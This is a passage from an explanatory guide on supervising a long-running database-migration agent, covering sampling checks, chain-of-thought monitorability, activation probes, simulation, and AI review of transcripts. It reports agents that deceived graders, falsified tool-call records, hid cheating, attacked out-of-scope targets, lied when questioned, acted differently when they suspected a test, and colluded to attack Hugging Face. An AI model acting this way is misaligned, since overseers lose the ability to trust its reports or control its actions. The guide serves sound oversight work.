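Three bad databases would therefore all go undetected about 30% of the time. The chance of missing them all first falls below 5% when seven are bad, so ten clean checks rule out seven or more bad databases at 95% confidence, but they can't rule out six. That is limited reassurance for a company about to lose its old databases. The probability that fewer than seven are bad isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely bad copies were to begin with.

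More checks help, but slowly. Ruling out three or more bad databases at the same confidence takes 19 clean checks, and ruling out any bad database at all takes clean checks on 30 of the 31.

The table's figures are also correct only if a check never misses a bad copy. If a check finds the fault only 80% of the time, the chance of missing all three bad databases rises from 30% to about 40%.

The colleague has to choose the ten at random rather than take the first ten on the list, because the agent may have started with the small, easy databases and may have lost an instruction by the time it reached the difficult ones. The colleague may also want to check the largest customers regardless of the draw, but should count those separately. If one of the ten is bad, the next step is to find the cause. A fault that began with a changed setting on Thursday probably affects every database the agent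 copied afterwards.

A faster check of every copy can make up for some of the sample's weakness. A script could confirm within minutes that all 31 copies exist, have every table and contain roughly the right number of old records. That would catch a half-copied table in any of them, so the slow comparison of ten would be needed only for subtler damage, such as garbled names.

### Effects that nobody expected

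The calculation works because every bad database is on the colleague's list of 31, but it doesn't cover side effects elsewhere. If the agent opened the new host's firewall to the whole internet on Tuesday, the colleague could check all 31 copies, find nothing wrong, and still not know about the firewall.

Agents sometimes cause damage unrelated to their task. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model had most often tried to change the home directory setting to point to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access without the usual protections. A user who checked only the code the agent had been working on might not have noticed the deletion for some time.

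If the colleague samples the agent's actions instead of its databases, one bad action is hard to find. If the run made 5,000 tool calls and one of them opened the firewall, reading 500 at random would give a 10% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require reading 4,750. The colleague would do much better to search the log for every command that deletes or sends something, grants access or spends money, and to read all of those.

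The harness's log may miss some effects, for instance when a script caused them and the log only records that the script ran. To find these, the colleague has to review whole categories on the systems themselves, including accounts on the new host, firewall rules, scheduled jobs, access keys and new charges on the provider's bill, where a second disk would show up. For each item, the colleague needs to find out who asked for it. Ideally, the colleague can compare the current settings with a copy from before Monday. Otherwise, creation dates can narrow the search to what has appeared since then. Some unexpected items may turn out to be the engineer's work rather than the agent's.

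Deletions are harder to check because a deleted item has no creation date to sort by. An older backup or inventory may show what used to be there. Emails leave no trace on either host, so the colleague has to search the mail server for anything the agent sent, and perhaps ask a few customers what they received.

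## Working out what the agent plans to do next

Even a perfect check of the 31 finished databases would leave nine that the agent hasn't finished, and the colleague needs some idea of how it will handle them. The obvious question is what the agent plans to do, but "plans" can mean four different things:

- A goal is the outcome that the agent's actions serve. In the migration run, it is 40 customers with working databases on the new host.
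- A plan is a set of steps that exists somewhere before the agent takes them, such as a task list with database 34 next.
- A commitment is something already in motion that will happen unless someone prevents it, such as the cleanup job at two o'clock.
- A disposition is what the model would do if the harness called it in a given situation, for example after a failed copy check.

The colleague can look up a commitment in a scheduler and a plan in a file. A disposition is a set of probabilities, P(action | context), which the colleague can only estimate. Goals, plans, commitments and dispositions can also change separately. An agent may keep its goal and change its plan, and a commitment such as the cleanup no longer depends on either.

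### Whether there is a plan to find

A language-model agent arguably has no plan except the one in its files. The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything that carries over must be in the text that the harness sends it or in the systems that the agent has changed. If neither settles what the agent will do if database 34 fails its check, there is no decision yet for the colleague to find. The agent will decide only if the check fails, and it might decide differently on a second try, as Wu and colleagues' restored agents often did.

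The argument is weaker over short stretches. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into text. Before the model had written any of the second line, the translation already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end it. The researchers then altered the internal activity to fit a mouse instead of a rabbit. This worked about half the time, usually producing a line that ended in "mouse" or "house". The model had therefore planned its rhyme in advance, and the plan affected what it wrote.

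A model can also settle on an answer before a tool call and keep it afterward. The same researchers asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its internal activity indicated that it had worked out the answer while reading the question, and that it later relied more on that answer than on the tool's. Similarly, an agent that had "decided" beforehand that the copy was good could rely more on that decision than on the result of its copy check.

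This is consistent with the point about memory. When the harness sends the same text again, the model recomputes much the same internal activity (or the server reuses the stored computations), so an expectation can form again at every step while the text that produced it stays in the context. But these experiments cover only a line of verse and a short sum, so they are not evidence that a model holds an unwritten intention about Monday's work through hundreds of steps and several compactions.

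An agent's consistent tendency to do something can matter as much to its overseer as a plan to do it. If an agent restarted 100 times from its current context would delete the old databases 95 times, its overseer should prepare for the deletion, even though the agent may have no stored plan to delete them.

### Plan files and queues

The task list and the queues are the easiest evidence to gather, and the colleague should check whether a scheduler or only the model will act on each entry. An entry that a scheduler will act on is a commitment and no longer depends on what the model decides. Any other entry is a plan, which has an effect only when the harness puts it in the prompt or the agent opens the file.

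A plan file can also be out of date. The agent may have written it on Wednesday and changed its plan on Friday without editing the file. The colleague can compare the file with what the agent has done since. If the agent took the first 31 databases in the order of the list, it will probably take database 34 after the two now in progress. If it has already departed from the list several times, the order is a weak guide. Either way, the list is unlikely to cover what the agent will do after a failure, when its choice matters most.

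Some of the work an agent has scheduled may be carried out by other agents, which have dispositions of their own. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which a user asked the model to set up an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them and merge the repairs. The model gave the helper every available action across its chat, source-control and task-system connections, switched off approval for individual actions and scheduled it. An overseer could learn from the scheduler entry when the helper would next run, but not what it would do.

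### What the chain of thought reveals

The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, is often the closest thing to a statement of intent in a transcript. If the agent wrote on Friday that it would remove the old copies once database 40 was finished, the colleague learns of a plan that isn't in the task list. How much the colleague can rely on it depends on whether the written reasoning produces the agent's actions.

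*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a faithful chain of thought as one through which the prompt affects the answer:

prompt → chain of thought → answer

A model's written reasoning is unfaithful if the prompt also affects the answer directly, bypassing the reasoning. This definition leads to two tests: whether the reasoning contains enough to determine the answer (sufficiency), and whether the model actually uses it (necessity). Reasoning can pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test, for instance when a model settles on an answer from the prompt and then writes a good argument for it.

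Many experiments look for the direct route by asking a model the same question with and without a hint at one of the answers. Researchers pick out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews several such studies, which found that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it. In the best-known study, by Chen and colleagues in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

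The effect also appears in a newer model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included in its instructions a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without that line it always gave an odd number. This was a toy case, and the researchers found the behaviour sensitive to the exact prompt.

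A model's written reasoning can also reach an answer at a different point than the model does internally. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the two points across nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning problems. They often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled on an answer. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the largest ones. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites related work in which the reasoning had less and less influence on the answer after 70–85% of its length. An overseer who reads only the last lines before a command may therefore be reading the part of the reasoning that influenced it least.

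However, an overseer doesn't need the chain of thought to be perfectly faithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can use the chain of thought to tell if a model is taking dangerous actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured monitorability in 24 test environments. Depending on the environment, a monitoring model had to detect the influence of a planted hint, identify the steps a model had taken, or predict an outcome such as cheating on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

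Nine months later, OpenAI ran these evaluations on GPT-6 Astra and found that its chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs and was sometimes empty. But in one set of health questions, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor even when it was longer. A patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to that opinion. In impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its cheating workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol had more openly described getting around a restriction. Monitors still did clearly better when they could read the reasoning than when they could read only the actions.

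The colleague can therefore rely on the chain of thought more for some decisions than for others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. The agent probably needs some written reasoning to fit seven more copies within the limits of two hosts. It needs none to run a single deletion command, so the absence of that command from its reasoning is poor evidence that it won't run it. Such omissions are also becoming less informative. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which OpenAI cites, suggest that the length of task a model can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

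A model may reason explicitly about a rule and still break it. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network and read its reasoning on a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong. Astra considered the permitted scope in all of these runs, but still often attacked targets outside it. If the migration agent's latest reasoning mentions that the old databases may be needed, the colleague knows that the agent has considered this, but not what it will decide.

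Some overseers can't read the agent's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

### Inferring a goal from past actions

Actions are harder to dispute than reasoning. Working backwards from what an agent did to what it was trying to achieve is known as inverse planning, and its mathematics is Bayes' rule:

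P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

Suppose the log shows that on Friday the agent deleted several replicas, which are spare copies of databases, from the new host. The colleague considers two goals, "finish the migration" and "free disk space". The engineer's instructions make the first much more likely, so before looking at the deletion the colleague puts the odds at 9 to 1. Deleting replicas is 20 times likelier for an agent that wants to free disk space. The odds then become

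9 × 1 : 1 × 20 = 9 : 20

so the probability of "free disk space" rises from 10% to 20/29, or about 69%. That would be worrying, because an agent that wants more space may delete the old databases as well.

But the calculation covers only the goals that the colleague thought of. Suppose the engineer had also passed on a customer's request to erase personal data, and the agent deleted the replicas that contained it. If the colleague had listed this goal and considered it as likely beforehand as "free disk space", the result would have been quite different:

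| Goal | Weight before the deletion | Chance of deleting replicas | Result with two goals | Result with three goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the migration | 9 | 1% | 31.0% | 8.3% |
| Free disk space | 1 | 20% | 69.0% | 18.3% |
| Erase a customer's data | 1 | 80% | not considered | 73.4% |

More evidence can make the colleague who left out the right explanation more confident in the wrong one. If the agent deletes another set of replicas, and the chances in the table apply again independently, the probability of "free disk space" rises to 98% with two goals on the list but falls to 6% with all three.

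Reserving some probability for "something else" helps, although nobody can say exactly how likely an action is under a goal that nobody has thought of. Looking for actions that the listed goals explain badly is a better precaution. An agent trying to free disk space would probably have started with the largest replicas. If it deleted only one customer's replicas, the colleague should look for a reason connected with that customer.

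The chances in the table also assume that an agent's actions reflect its goals, but an agent may make a mistake, as GPT-5.6 did when it deleted users' home directories. OpenAI concludes from its tests that a monitor can recognise many severe kinds of misbehaviour from highly destructive actions alone, but that honest mistakes can be hard to tell from subtle, deliberate ones. It gives the example of a model that does badly in a safety evaluation, where the actions may not show whether the model lacked the ability or held back.

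### Asking the agent

The colleague could also ask the agent what it will do if database 34 fails its check. The reply would take a minute and might be right, but the model would be making a new prediction from context the colleague can also read, not looking up a stored decision. Asking can also change what the agent does next, so it is safer to ask a copy that has the same context but no working tools.

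Models often give unreliable accounts of what caused their behaviour. The hint experiments look for influences that are missing from the reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which the reasoning does contain the influence, and finds that it affects the output but models don't acknowledge it.

The colleague may learn more from these questions by also reading the reasoning that precedes each reply, if the provider shows it. In its 2025 evaluations, OpenAI left a model's prompt, reasoning and answer in place and then asked something like "Did you do something sketchy?" A monitor that could read the new reasoning became better at judging the original behaviour, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. A monitor that saw only the reply improved less. OpenAI's explanation is that models are less forthcoming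 in their answers than in the reasoning before them. These results were preliminary and came from models that are now several generations old.

Newer models can still give false answers about their own misbehavior, which is when an overseer most needs to be able to trust them. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In response to some of the follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or failed to correct them.

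Specific questions are more useful than general ones because the colleague can check the answers. If asked "What will you do next?", the agent may just restate its task list. The colleague could instead ask "Which command would you run first if the row counts for database 34 didn't match?" and compare the answer with what copies of the agent do in that situation. If ten copies give five different answers, the agent probably has no settled plan. Ten identical answers would be more encouraging, but they could all contain the same mistake.

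### Translating internal activity into text

While it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. These determine its next word, so in principle they are a more direct record of what drives it than anything it writes. The tool that found the planned rhyme, a natural language autoencoder, turns them into readable text with two further copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training reduces the average error

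E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. A description that leaves out something important should make the numbers harder to rebuild. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The method has found motives that did not appear in a model's written output. In testing, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations mentioned someone who would grade the work and described the extra line as a way to mislead that person. If an agent marked database 9 as done for a similar reason, that reason might not appear in its transcript either.

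Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two advantages to using the verbalizer instead of asking the model. The verbalizer receives only a single activation, so it is more likely to report what the model represented at that moment, whereas a model answering a question can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation. Training also rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation fully, while a dishonest model may lie when asked.

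The descriptions also contain invented claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a particular source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often correct than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. But the researchers could measure this only for claims about the input text, which they could check against the text itself. They couldn't check claims about what a model intends in the same way, so they backed up their main examples with other methods.

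The tool can also miss things. In one test scenario, it detected less suspicion of being tested than the model had openly written. The researchers had sampled only 50 words or word fragments from replies that ran to thousands, and even samples next to the written suspicion often didn't reveal it. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a simpler tool that uses a single linear map for each layer to read out concepts at a model's intermediate layers. They present it as an early result.

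*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. The team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on these translation tools, though the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without putting its reasoning into words.

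The colleague in the migration run probably can't use any of these tools, which require the model's activations. A company that rents a model through a public interface doesn't receive those. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could try, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released code and trained autoencoders for several such models. Even then, the activations would show what the model represents at the current step, but not how it will react to a failed check it hasn't yet seen.

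### Running copies forward

Running copies of the agent is the most direct way to estimate a disposition. The colleague gives a copy the current context, adds the event in question, such as a failed check on database 34, and sees what it does. The copy has to use simulated tools, because with the real passwords it would change real databases.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes the basic method for conversations, which is to hold a past conversation fixed, have a new model write the next reply, and check that reply for misbehaviour. Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and outside systems, which someone has to rebuild.

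OpenAI tried this before releasing GPT-6 Astra, using 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had the new model write that turn again in the normal harness. Another language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace. To check the realism, a judging model compared the original and simulated runs and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

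The simulation produced 34 flags (0.063% of tasks) for serious misbehaviour by Astra, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, 100 simulated runs would have only about a 6% chance of including even one case. But an average over ordinary tasks is weak evidence about one particular agent. After six days with a lost instruction and a nearly full disk, the migration agent might be far more likely to delete something than a typical Codex session.

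If 20 of 100 copies respond to the failed check by deleting the old database and starting again, the colleague has found a strong disposition. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate all 100 copies would avoid the deletion about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Small risks also add up over a long run, so an action with a 0.5% chance at each of 200 steps has a 63% chance of happening at least once.

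Simulating the agent's next steps need not take long. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose developers ran batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. Tools that would change data returned made-up responses in the right format, so the simulation didn't test side effects or lasting changes in the underlying systems. The same gap would be serious for the migration agent. If a copy of the agent opened the cleanup script, a simulator without access to the real file would have to invent its contents.

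The main objection to simulation is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests rose from 0% to roughly 8% when researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an earlier experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo altered the written reasoning instead. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and less common when they added such thoughts.

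Astra's reasoning showed such suspicion in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated Codex runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Several models had produced the original runs, so the simulation may not account for the whole difference. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which suggests that suspicion doesn't explain Astra's better result.

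That check can't remove suspicion that a model doesn't voice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6's activations in 16 evaluations and found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts in ten of them. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced it. Their measure is approximate, and it also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions.

An agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make the test overstate the danger in real use. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that the network might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted the simulator's errors. It may have attacked forbidden targets because it believed nobody could get hurt. AISI hasn't settled the question, but it notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking forbidden actions in real incidents, so an agent acting on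 this belief could still hurt people.

Unlike these tests, a simulation of the migration run would start the copies from six days of real work, which they would be much less likely to take for an exercise than an invented scenario. The colleague could preserve some of that realism by replaying recorded tool results whenever a copy repeats an earlier query, and by stopping each copy after a few steps, before the simulator has to invent much.

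## Using AI to read records too long for people

The colleague has to know what is in the transcripts to choose which situations to simulate. If each of the migration run's 5,000 tool calls added 600 tokens of reasoning and output, the transcripts would contain 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read them once. The colleague has about ten hours before the cleanup, so a language model will have to do most of the reading.

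Even much shorter logs take people a long time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts find the cause of 184 failed agent runs. The work took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the answers.

### How an AI reader works through a long record

The simplest tool is a text search. The colleague can find every mention of "cleanup" in seconds, but that search will miss a message where the engineer wrote "get rid of the old stuff on Saturday".

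A sweep can find that message. Software splits the transcripts into pieces that fit into a model's context and runs the same question on each one, such as "Does anyone here give, change or withdraw permission to delete something?" The model returns the relevant entries and their step numbers. A sweep covers the whole record, but the model processes each piece separately, so it may miss an entry from Monday that matters only because of one from Thursday.

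*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses layered summaries to read long logs. The model reads one segment of the log in full, along with summaries of all the others. These summaries lose details, as compaction does, but the model reads each segment in full when its turn comes.

A dependency graph goes further by linking each step to the later steps that used its results. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use such a graph to work backward from a failure. Suppose customer 17 reports that all of last year's orders are missing:

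1. The reader starts where the failure became visible, at the customer's application.
2. It follows the links backward. The agent switched the application because copy check 17 had passed. The check compared record counts from both hosts, and the counts covered the tables on a list that the agent wrote on Monday.
3. It goes forward through the same steps and marks where an error entered, which steps passed it on and whether any step corrected it. Monday's list left out the table of archived orders, and every later step relied on the list.
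4. For each suspicious step, it considers whether correcting that step would have prevented the failure. A correct list would have.

The second stage removes thousands of unrelated steps. Liao and colleagues look separately for loops, in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful attempt, because a loop may not have a chain of information to follow.

The links help most when the faulty step looks normal. In one log that Deng and colleagues discuss, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compared it with a second ranking at step 16, and the system gave the wrong answer at step 19. The table was correct, but the second agent had overlooked the tenth film and counted the eleventh. A reader would notice this mistake only by checking step 16 against the table from step 12.

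### Finding the step responsible for a failure

The 184 failures became a benchmark called Who&When. The reader has to find the decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues define as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success:

t* = min { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }

The experts judged this from the logs, so a score on Who&When measures agreement with their judgement, not whether correcting the step would have saved the run.

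Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a model to find a mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. The best result was 14.2% for finding the exact step and 53.5% for naming the responsible agent. On logs from a carefully hand-built system, no method found the step more than 8.77% of the time. TRAIL, another collection from 2025, contains agent traces with human annotations and a classification of errors.

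Scores have risen a lot since then. Deng and colleagues ran the three original methods and their own on all 184 failures, using newer models. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the results were:

| Method | Exact step found | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| Dependency graph and segment summaries | 52.7% | 71.7% |

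Better models explain part of the improvement. Repeated halving now finds the exact step in 31.5% to 37.5% of cases, depending on the model, more than twice the best result of 2025. This comparison is approximate because the 2025 scores average tests where the reader knew the right answer to the task with tests where it didn't. The method matters at least as much as the model, since one of these models finds the step only 17.9% of the time when it reads the whole log at once.

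The last column may be more useful to an overseer. Someone who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway gains little from the graph, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading everything at once came within three steps slightly more often than using the graph. But three steps is a large part of a short log. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that most guesses were within five steps of the right one on the benchmark's automatically generated systems, while many missed by more than 30 on the hand-built system. The model in that test was small, but the migration run is also so long that a miss of 30 steps would not count as large.

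It is hard to say which method is now the best because researchers have compared their methods with different alternatives. Liao and colleagues report beating the previous best step scores by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, report gains of 9.19 and 5.65 points from a different approach. They train a small program to recognize the responsible step from a model's internal activity as the model reads the log, without asking it to write an analysis.

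In a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, researchers insert the errors, so the right answer is known in advance. Deng and colleagues' method finds 80.3% of the steps with errors, compared with 69.7% for reading everything at once. These scores probably overstate how well a reader would do on natural failures. The data can also give the answer away. Before running its own tests, *BLADE* (2026) removed labels that revealed where the errors were.

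All these tests begin with a run that has failed, but the colleague doesn't know whether the migration failed. There may be no missing order to trace back from, only 31 "done" marks. The graph becomes useful once a check finds a bad copy, and until then the colleague has to rely on searches and sweeps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even when a failure is known, the same trace may support several explanations. An AI reader that names step 310 may have found a plausible cause rather than the actual one.

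### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The largest public example of this kind of reading is the outside investigation of the July 2026 incident, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits to find out how agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other came to attack Hugging Face together.

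The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Most transcripts were many millions of tokens long. If the average was five million, one person reading full time would need about 160 years to read them all. The investigators instead used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and many of these agents managed subagents of their own. This used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. METR accepted no payment.

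The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set. Each looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. For each relevant entry, the model explained the context and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, then wrote a report. The investigators read reports and a selection of passages.

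Some sweeps returned many false hits. One looked for agents that had considered alerting a human and found ten examples, of which only three to six were real. These errors were easy to correct because there were only ten examples to check. But the AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis in total, more than the investigators had time to read. A colleague who orders twelve sweeps of the migration run could have the same problem by Saturday evening.

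### Measuring what the records leave out

An AI reader can read every transcript it receives and still miss most of what happened, because the available records may contain only a small share of it. To estimate that share, called coverage, an investigator needs a second record of the same events. The message board served this purpose, since every message on it should match an action in someone's transcript.

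At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI reader look for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reader found who wrote only three of those. OpenAI later found who wrote six, and in a larger sample it traced about a quarter of the attack messages. The 285 transcripts therefore contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

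On the third visit, the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages:

- For 93, the reader found the exact action that had sent the message.
- For six more, it found the likely author but not the action.
- For one, it found neither.

Nearly all the authors were in the set, so METR concludes that its agents accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But parts of their transcripts were missing, so the set contained only a little over 90% of that activity. Finding 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true figure between about 86% and 97%. Most of the gaps came from transcripts that ended early or from resets of the agents' machines, which erased recent entries. In its reasoning, one agent mentions messages that it had evidently sent but did not remember.

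The test can't detect activity that wasn't recorded on the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting anything could not have appeared in the sample. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, although METR's sweeps suggest this was a small part of their communication.

The colleague can run the same test on the migration, using the new host's log. If an AI reader finds the tool calls behind 45 of 50 changes sampled at random from that log, the transcripts cover about 90% of the changes. The other five are worth checking because they may be the engineer's repairs.

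The fuller data also let the investigators correct mistakes. They had taken the word "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a stage of a project, but it was an agent's name. After the second visit they were still unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. With nearly complete transcripts they could see who had written and read each message, and they found that one agent had handed out hundreds of assignments. They learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified records of their tool calls. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this.

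### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so it was difficult to tell which agent had discovered a technique and which had copied it.

The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in the output of a command. Between two such moments they assumed that every entry took equally long. If entry a was at time t_a and entry b at time t_b, the estimate for an entry k between them is

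t_k = t_a + (k − a) / (b − a) × (t_b − t_a)

Suppose the migration agent sees 14:00 at entry 2,200 and 15:00 at entry 2,300. The estimate for entry 2,225 is then 14:15. But if the agent spent 40 minutes of that hour waiting for one copy command at entry 2,210, the true time is about 14:45.

To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes of the true time. These results make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had a close neighbour. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

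OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. METR's estimates were right to within seconds for the ten where the agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the other ten. METR warns that times near the start or end of a transcript may be wrong by hours. One case of tampering seemed to come before the message board existed, which METR attributes to a wrong time, entries in the wrong order or a false hit.

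An overseer can safely use such times to tell Wednesday's work from Thursday's, but they are poor evidence that one event caused another two minutes later.

### What the AI readers got wrong

METR acknowledges that its AI readers made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are other errors it hasn't found. It thinks a competent human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them, but no human had enough time.

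The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second reader to review the case, it suggested that the first reader might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

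This could easily happen in the migration run. The agent's reasoning may describe tonight's cleanup as routine, and a reader that has just gone through thousands of steps of it may repeat that description. It would probably help to give the reader the engineer's instructions and the hosts' logs before the agent's own explanations. METR found that better prompts improved the results somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

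The colleague should also ask the AI for a step number with every claim, then open a random selection of those steps. This reveals invented findings but not omissions. To estimate how much the AI misses, the colleague can check whether it finds events already known from another source. If the old host's log shows ten deletions and the AI finds eight of them in the transcripts, it probably also misses about a fifth of the deletions that only the transcripts show.

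Follow-up questions are easiest to answer while the records are still available. METR added one story to its report after leaving OpenAI's offices, and by then it couldn't establish whether the agent had run a risky experiment or only decided to.

### When the transcript itself is false

METR found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious tests of ways to fool an automated scorer. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but it can't rule them out, and its sweep missed at least one agent's tampering.

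OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. METR guesses that a scorer would have used transcripts like those. The two organisations may be describing different logs or different kinds of tampering. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report when it published its own, and didn't check OpenAI's claims.

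Until somebody resolves this, an overseer shouldn't assume that a transcript is safe from the agent because the harness wrote it. If an agent can change what a tool returns, the harness will record a false result and a hash chain will preserve it. An AI reader that sees only the transcript will report it as fact.

### Hugging Face's view from the other side

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the same events without the agents' reasoning, and at first it did not know whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its AI readers went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken people days. The AI readers worked out the order of events, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

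Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This is also good advice for anyone taking over an agent's supervision, because transcripts can contain passwords and customer data.

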